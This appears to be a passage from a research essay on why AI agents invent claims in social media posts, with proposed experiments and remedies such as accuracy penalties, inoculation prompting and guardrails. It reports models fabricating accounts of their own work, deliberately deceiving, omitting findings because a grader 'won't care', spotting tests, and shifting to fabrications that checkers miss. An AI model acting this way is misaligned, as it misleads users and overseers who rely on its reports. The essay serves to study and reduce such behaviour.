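The o3 findings do not establish why the model fabricated claims. Programmers often mention the machine they used, so o3 may have been making up the kind of answer a programmer would give. Its training may also have rewarded answers that looked plausible to a grader who could not see what the model had done. Such training would reward approval, but not engagement in the sense used here.

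Another o3 user got a reply saying the model had needed a weekend to read some documents, which had taken it 36 seconds. A person might well need a weekend, and users are unlikely to prefer an assistant that slow, so imitation of people explains this claim better than sycophancy does. OpusRouting's three days could have the same explanation.

Halstead and Westover argue that some of o3-mini's false claims are deliberate. When they gave it certain requests it could not fulfil, its written reasoning frequently showed an intention to deceive. They suggest that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, and they propose experiments to test this against other explanations. Fabricated claims by the same family of models may have different causes.

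### Testing whether engagement is the cause

Engagement can still make fabrication more common. To test this, a researcher could give one model a record of a day's work and have it write a post about that day many times, keeping the record, notes and tools the same while varying three things.

| What varies | One version | The other version | What the comparison controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gain followers | Write an equally lively post for a private diary | A livelier style may invite invention even without an audience |
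| Visible votes | Earlier posts with invented details have high scores | Earlier posts without them have high scores | Merely seeing votes, or examples of invented posts, may change the writing |
| Checking | Readers will compare the post with the logs | Readers will check the spelling | Any mention of checking may make the model more careful |

Combining these versions in every way gives eight conditions. Any claim about the day that has no basis in the record counts as fabricated. Whoever judges the posts should not know which condition produced them. It would help to count fabricated claims per factual claim as well as per post, because an agent that writes more has more opportunities to make things up.

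If engagement is a cause of fabrication, the model should fabricate more when it has been asked to gain followers and when the high-scoring posts are invented. If it also fabricates less when it expects readers to see the logs, its behaviour depends on the risk of being caught. OpusRouting's theory that nobody checks predicts this result. If the model is only misjudging how much time has passed, it should make about as many errors in all these conditions, but fewer when the record states the start time more clearly.

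The experiment needs relatively few posts. If the request for followers raises the share of fabricated posts from 5% to 10%, a researcher needs about 430 posts with the request and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. This is roughly 110 posts in each of the eight conditions.

El and Zou kept the request for likes in every prompt, so they did not compare the same model with and without a reason to impress its readers. OpusRouting's owner and AI Village did not make this comparison either.

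Votes from a simulated audience may also differ from those of real readers. Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, tested whether models could predict how particular users had reacted to popular tweets about COVID-19 vaccination. The users had retweeted, quoted the tweet, or written a new tweet on the same subject, and the three reactions were equally common. Given only the tweet, GPT-4o-mini, the model that played El and Zou's readers, was right 33.8% of the time, which is about chance. With information about the user, it reached 42.2%, and the best language model reached 53.2%. A much simpler classifier trained on real reactions reached 57.1%. Predicting the form of a reaction is a different task from choosing the better of two posts, but the result is a reason to test any finding about engagement with people too.

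Removing the audience from a prompt may not remove every incentive the model responds to. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Opus 5 was checking expenses and wrote that it would note an overlap between two charges, but its final answer left out the note. Descriptions of its internal processing included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. A model with a habit of pleasing graders might fabricate at the same rate with and without visible votes, in which case the experiment would miss the effect of rewards in its training.

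The agent may also recognise the experiment as a test, which might make it more careful than it would be on Moltbook. Researchers should therefore make the account, notes and earlier posts realistic. In findings included in the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Opus 5, when prompted, could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies 95% of the time. Those tests concerned sabotage of safety research, not social media posts.

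### Testing whether social media text is the cause

The most direct way to find out where a model learned to fabricate is to pretrain two models from scratch, one on data that includes social media text and one with the same amount of other text in its place. Researchers could give both models the same later training, then train one copy of each for likes and another copy without that reward.

These four models would test the two claims in the engagement explanation separately. If models trained for likes fabricate more whether or not they were also trained on social media text, the reward is enough to cause fabrication. If models trained on social media text fabricate more even without the reward, the text contributes independently. If only the model with both starts to fabricate, the reward's effect may depend on habits learned from the text.

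Pretraining is expensive, but small models might be enough for a first test. Removing all trace of social media from the training data is harder. Novels, interviews and personal blogs also contain first-person anecdotes, and news stories quote posts. Anthropic states that Opus 5's training data included synthetic text generated by other models. If those models had learned from forums, a new model trained on their text could pick up their habits without ever seeing a forum post.

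None of the studies described so far made this comparison for fabricated claims. Xing and colleagues and Brach and colleagues only trained existing models further. Even with the right test, their experiments could show only how more social media text affects a model that was probably already trained on a lot of it.

The alternative is to start from a fabricated post and trace it back to training documents. The simplest method is to search the training data for the post's wording. An exact copy of a distinctive anecdote would be strong evidence of its source. A match on a common phrase such as "my human asked me to" is weaker evidence, because a model can combine common phrases into a story that appears in no document.

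Another method estimates how much each document changed the model. Training on a document z moves the model's weights in the direction that makes z more probable. For a small step of size η, the effect on the log-probability of a post y is roughly

change in log p(y) ≈ η × (∇ log p(y) · ∇ log p(z))

Here ∇ log p is the gradient, which lists how the log-probability would respond to a change in each weight. If the gradients for z and y point in similar directions, learning z made y more likely. Researchers could calculate this score for many documents and test whether forum posts score higher than equally relevant manuals or news stories.

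This requires both the weights and the training data, so outside researchers cannot use it to study Claude or GPT models. The formula also describes a single training step, while pretraining takes many steps and the gradients change throughout. A document may also score highly for reasons unrelated to fabrication. For example, a refactoring manual could make OpusRouting's post more likely because it uses the same vocabulary. Comparing the invented post with a true post about the same job would remove some of this effect.

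None of the studies described so far has traced an agent's invented post in this way either. To confirm a tracing result, researchers would have to remove the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model and check whether it still made up the same kind of story.

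## Training and reward conditions that reduce fabrication

Developers can try to reduce fabrication without knowing where a model learned it, and the incentive is a natural place to start. Suppose an invented detail raises a post's chance of winning a contest for readers' votes by g, a checker catches the detail with probability d, and each catch costs L, measured in wins. Fabrication pays as long as

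g > d × L

If the invented detail adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning and the checker catches it once in 20 times, g and d are both 0.05, so the penalty has to be larger than one win. Disqualifying the post is not enough, because if an honest post wins half its contests, the embellished one wins 55%, and disqualifying one in 20 of those lowers that only to about 52%. Disqualification alone removes the advantage only if the checker catches more than about 9% of the invented details.

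The model doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training on the results can make it behave as if it had.

### Adding accuracy to the reward

Corbitt fixed his Hacker News title writer by giving unsupported titles a score of zero, which worked because the checker could easily detect them. The layoff headline raised the reward model's predicted score from about 1.1 to 5.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a score of zero removes the incentive only if the checker catches more than 79% of such titles. A checker with access to the article should catch that many when the headline is about Google and the article is about databases. Subtler exaggerations gain fewer votes, but the checker also misses them more often.

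Training against an imperfect checker favours the kinds of fabrication it misses. Suppose the checker catches half of all invented figures but only 1% of invented anecdotes, and each fabrication it catches is penalised by the equivalent of two wins. The average penalty is then one win for an invented figure and 0.02 wins for an invented anecdote. If either raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, or 0.05 wins on average, training removes the figures and encourages the anecdotes. The checker would detect less fabrication, but only because the model had switched to stories that are hard to verify.

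A penalty of more than five wins would remove the anecdotes too, but it would also make false alarms expensive. If the checker wrongly flags a true detail with probability a, and true details are as appealing as invented ones, the penalty removes the invented details and keeps the true ones only when

g/d < L < g/a

If the checker can't tell true anecdotes from invented ones, d equals a and no penalty can meet both conditions, so training either keeps both kinds or removes both. Removing every unverifiable anecdote may be acceptable for an agent whose whole history is in its logs, but it would be a serious loss for a tool that helps people write about themselves.

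*IR³* (2026) describes a way to automatically set such a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developer did not intend. In one version of the method, the penalty grows while estimated hacking is above a chosen ceiling and shrinks once it falls below. If developers used this method against fabrication, they would not need to know g and d in advance. But the penalty would also shrink once the writer switched to fabrications that the checker misses.

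A checker may also respond to things other than the evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested fact-checking models that receive a reliability label with each piece of evidence. The researchers swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the texts or source names. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to search further responded to the labels as the researchers thought they should. It is sensible for a fact-checker to use reliability labels, but a writing model trained against such a checker could learn to attribute its claims to well-rated outlets, which is easier than finding support for them.

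### Readers who can see the source

El and Zou's simulated readers voted without seeing the news article. Showing it to them would let them check the posts against it. Suppose an invented number gives a post a 60% chance of being chosen by a reader who doesn't check, while a reader who checks always chooses the other post. If a sixth of the readers check, the advantage disappears. If half of them check, each reader has a 30% chance of choosing the post with the invented number, and that post wins only about 3% of contests among 20 readers.

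El and Zou did not try this. Readers may not use the source well even when they have access to it. People in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes with a long passage and still accepted many wrong answers. When an agent writes about its own day, readers have no source to consult unless somebody publishes the agent's logs.

### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Another possibility is to change whose approval a model is trained to win. Community Notes, a feature of X, lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training language models on these ratings. Three of its authors work on Community Notes at X.

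The system predicts each rating as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generously user u rates notes, and f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The note's score is i_n, which is how helpful people find note n regardless of viewpoint.

For example, if two opposed groups have f_u = 1 and f_u = −1, a note with f_n = 0.4 that flatters the first group gets ratings 0.4 higher from that group and 0.4 lower from the other. If 80% of the raters belong to the flattered group, the note's plain average rises by 0.24. The last term in the formula accounts for this whole increase, so i_n doesn't change and the note gets no reward for the flattery.

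Under the proposal, a reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The developers would calculate i_n from those predictions and use it as the reward. The paper reports no training results. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could become very good at writing notes that look neutral and well supported but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also expect the model to settle on a bland style unless the reward encourages variety.

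This kind of reward should work best against false claims that one group has a reason to doubt. For example, a politician's supporters will look closely at a story that damages the politician. But neither group has a reason to doubt an invented story about a refactoring job, so both may like it, and its i_n would rise as it would for a true story.

### When people are rewarded for accuracy

Experiments with people suggest that changing a platform's rewards can reduce the spread of falsehoods. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (2023), Globig, Holtz and Sharot added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated social network. Whether a post was true affected participants' use of these buttons more than their use of likes and dislikes. Participants who received trust and distrust reactions also shared more true posts relative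 to false ones.

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (2023), Ceylan, Anderson and Wood attributed much of the sharing of false news to habits that platforms' rewards had built up. The 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40% of the false news shared in the research. The researchers also found that rewarding accuracy could build a habit of sharing true news instead.

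These findings apply only partly to models. The participants chose which existing headlines to share and did not make any up. They could also recognise some false headlines, but no reader can recognise a false claim about what an agent did yesterday, so a "trust" button would reward stories that sound plausible.

People also adapt to reactions as they receive them, but the Moltbook research described earlier found that votes had little average effect on the content of agents' next posts. New reaction buttons on a site for agents might therefore change very little. Such reactions are more promising as rewards in training, where they would change the model's weights. El and Zou's personas could just as easily choose the post they trust more as the one they like more, although they would need to read the article to choose well.

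### Asking for the fault during fine-tuning

Sometimes developers can't fix the reward or remove the bad examples, because the same post is well written and partly invented. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that when wanted and unwanted behaviour occur together, filtering discards useful training examples and may leave few clean ones.

Inoculation prompting keeps those examples but adds an instruction that asks for the fault. Developers leave this instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English but often still in capitals.

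They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. For example, suppose a model invents an anecdote with probability p and otherwise answers honestly. Training on an invented anecdote then shifts the model towards inventing by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This value is 0.98 if p is 2%, but only 0.10 if an instruction to make up a story raises p to 90%.

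A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), studied a setting closer to social media. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 24,000 pairs of posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, selecting replies that were both persuasive and toxic. During training, they added inoculation instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". Four of the five instructions they tried lowered the model's later harassment score, compared with ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. The replies also became slightly more persuasive.

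Inoculation might also reduce fabrication. A developer training a model on popular posts could add "make up a vivid experience that will get likes" to the training prompts, then leave it out after training. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning would be a natural place to test this because it is close to the supervised training that Wichers and colleagues studied, though El and Zou's prompts all asked for faithfulness instead.

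The instruction would need careful wording. In a test of sycophancy on maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour before training usually inoculate better. The Reddit and coding experiments also showed early signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

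It also matters which fault the training instruction names. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training, in three settings. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour in the training examples, such as writing insecure code. By analogy, telling a model in training that it is a liar might stop dishonesty from spreading to other tasks without stopping the model from inventing anecdotes in posts, so the instruction would have to mention invented anecdotes specifically.

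Results conflict for reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole on nearly every training task when the prompt encouraged it, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the encouragement. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other research in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. The more favourable result therefore may not hold for an agent trained on live votes.

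Some prompts can still bring the behaviour back after successful inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to do so if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one in training. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. The finding is still a worry for Moltbook, whose instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. If a model had been inoculated with "make up a story about helping your human", that harmless suggestion might produce an internal state much like the one in training.

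*Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes a partial solution. It uses the inoculation prompt only for the mixed examples and trains on the clean ones with ordinary prompts, so that the model also learns what to do when the prompt doesn't request the fault. For agents, the clean examples could be posts that someone has checked against logs.

### Labels in the training text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the text and the language model learns which words are likely given the score. In practice, developers can tag each piece of text as good or bad, train the model on both kinds, and later ask it to continue text tagged as good. Models trained this way satisfied the preferences much better than models that had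 ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 stories about bosses, 300 of them invented, and a labeller tags 80% of the invented stories and 5% of the true ones as bad. That leaves 60 invented and 665 true stories tagged as good, so the invented share falls from 30% to about 8%. Deleting the stories tagged as bad would give the same 8%, but the model would learn nothing from those 275 stories, including how unreliable stories differ from reliable ones.

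Both methods fail if the labeller can't tell which stories are invented. If the tags are random, the share stays at 30%. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the kinds of text that a model shouldn't imitate, but *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, names toxicity, personal data and code style as the test tasks, all of which a program can detect from the text alone. Even a correct label for truth would mark an honest employee's story as good, although the same story is false when a model tells it.

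Developers can label training documents by source without judging whether each one is true. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text for most of pretraining and left the addresses out at the end. This made training up to 33% faster, and prompting the finished model with a suitable address could reduce harmful output. Such labels could teach a model that first-person stories are common on forums and rare in manuals. The study did not examine whether the effect survives later training.

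The weakness is that a forum-like setting may bring back the kind of writing found on forums. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) finds that models trained with such context are easier to steer, and warns that people could use this to produce untruthful content. An agent on Moltbook constantly reads threads, usernames and vote counts, and these cues may have the same effect as a forum's address, even if its developers never show it one.

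Other researchers mark unwanted text with a special token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trains a model on documents explaining that the token switches on a training mode for misbehaviour, which should not affect ordinary use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that nearby cues can reactivate the behaviour without the token. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) places a token before hazardous sentences about biology, which it finds by comparing each sentence's meaning with two groups of keywords. Setting the threshold too low marks harmless sentences and makes the model refuse too much, while setting it too high leaves hazardous sentences unmarked. A similar comparison would not separate invented boss stories from true ones, because both use the same vocabulary.

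### Why a warning may not help

A model trained on a text may come to treat its claims as true even when the text is plainly labelled false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negation Neglect* with six made-up claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents that presented each claim as true, but added several sentences before and after each document warning that it was fabricated. They then measured how often the model's answers treated the claim as true.

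| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The model mostly interpreted the warnings correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but the warnings had almost no effect when it was trained on the same documents. Labeling the claims as fiction also failed in a smaller Qwen model. Negating the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked, with rates of 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

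A correction under a viral post has the same form as one of these warnings. If developers train on the post and the correction together, the model may learn the claim anyway, though corrections that give the true facts should help somewhat. The result may be weaker in pretraining, where the training data includes many other documents about the same subject. The experiment also tested whether models came to believe particular claims, not whether they learned to make up new ones.

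This seems to contradict the results for inoculation, where an added sentence does protect the model. The position of the claim may explain the difference. In a short experiment outside the paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though it still trained on the full documents. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, because the model has less to learn from training when the prompt already contains the claim. When a warning labels the claim as false, the model still has to learn to predict the claim.

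The kind of warning may matter too. *gabeorosan's Shortform* describes informal experiments, inspired by this work, in which models mostly ignored "The document below is false" but believed the claims less when the document named a well-known fiction author or quoted an expert's denial. The post gives no figures, but its results suggest that labels may work better when they resemble the ways people already mark unreliable text.

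### Instructions and guardrails for agents

Someone who runs an agent on a commercial model can't change its weights and has to rely on instructions and software. El and Zou's instruction to stay faithful did not stop Qwen's fabrication from rising in training, but an agent that isn't in training faces less pressure to fabricate. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o that it was a factual assistant and should not produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their classifier labelled 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, about the same as without the instruction.

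This was a severe test because the user asked for exactly what the instruction forbade, whereas an owner who asks for followers isn't asking for falsehoods. Fine-tuning worked better than the instruction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 using propagandistic and neutral articles on the same subjects reduced the share of its output classed as propaganda from 77% to between 10% and 28%, depending on the method, though the classifier judged style rather than accuracy. Developers could fine-tune an agent the same way, using pairs of posts about the same day's log, one accurate and one embellished.

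*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* tested guardrail settings on Moltbook by running 13 agents for a week, in May 2026 or shortly before, with about 400 sessions each. Four of the agents differed in how freely they could act and whether they kept notes. The two cautious agents had to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe before posting it, and stay silent if they were unsure.

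The researchers measured post length, the range of communities, and how often agents asked questions, contradicted others or hedged. They did not check whether any post was accurate. Hedging words such as "maybe" made up 0.21% of the cautious agents' text, compared with 0.19% and 0.26% for the two freer agents. The accuracy question had no visible effect on how certain the agents sounded, but with one agent per setting, the study couldn't have detected a small effect.

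The agents' other instructions may have weakened the guardrail. All 13 followed a shared routine that included commenting on posts in every session, but the cautious ones also had a rule not to act when in doubt. Their standard personality file began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An owner who wants fewer invented experiences could try removing that line first.

An instruction to be accurate also doesn't help an agent that can't check its claims. One cautious agent kept no notes and had instructions not to read earlier logs, so it would have had little basis for a claim about last week, although the software may have kept some of its history in the running session. Giving an agent its complete logs makes honesty easier because it can look up, for example, when a program started, but the agent may still not use them. In AI Village, Opus 4.1 ignored the rejection in its notes.

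A stricter guardrail would run outside the model and block any post about the agent's own actions that has no matching log entry. With complete logs, d would be close to 1, so blocking the post would be a sufficient penalty. The agent could still invent things that the logs don't cover, such as a conversation its owner had at dinner.

### Which remedies have faced fabricated posts?

The table orders the remedies by how directly they have been tested on fabricated posts. Only Corbitt applied a remedy to a writer that was already fabricating.

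| Remedy | Closest test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy check in the reward | Corbitt's Hacker News titles | Unsupported titles, without figures |
| Instruction to be truthful | El and Zou's news posts | Invented numbers, but with no version lacking the instruction |
| Social rewards for accuracy | Globig and colleagues; Ceylan and colleagues | False news that people shared |
| Warnings on false text | Mayne and colleagues | Belief in false claims, which hardly fell |
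| Inoculation prompting | Wichers and colleagues | Toxicity in replies to Reddit posts |
| Guardrail settings | *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* | Length, style and range of Moltbook posts |
| Fine-tuning on paired articles | Jose and colleagues | Propaganda style |
| Quality labels in pretraining | Korbak and colleagues | Toxicity, personal data and code style |
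| Ratings across opposed groups | Li and colleagues | Nothing yet, as it is a proposal |

Several of these conditions could move up the table with little extra work, because El and Zou's experiment already has a writer model whose fabrication rises with training, a judge and 1,024 test articles. Researchers could repeat it three times, once with readers who see the article, once with a penalty for unsupported numbers, and once with the writer prompted to invent numbers during training. A person should then check a sample of the posts for invented quotations and scenes, because the writer may have learned to avoid only the numbers that the judge looks for.
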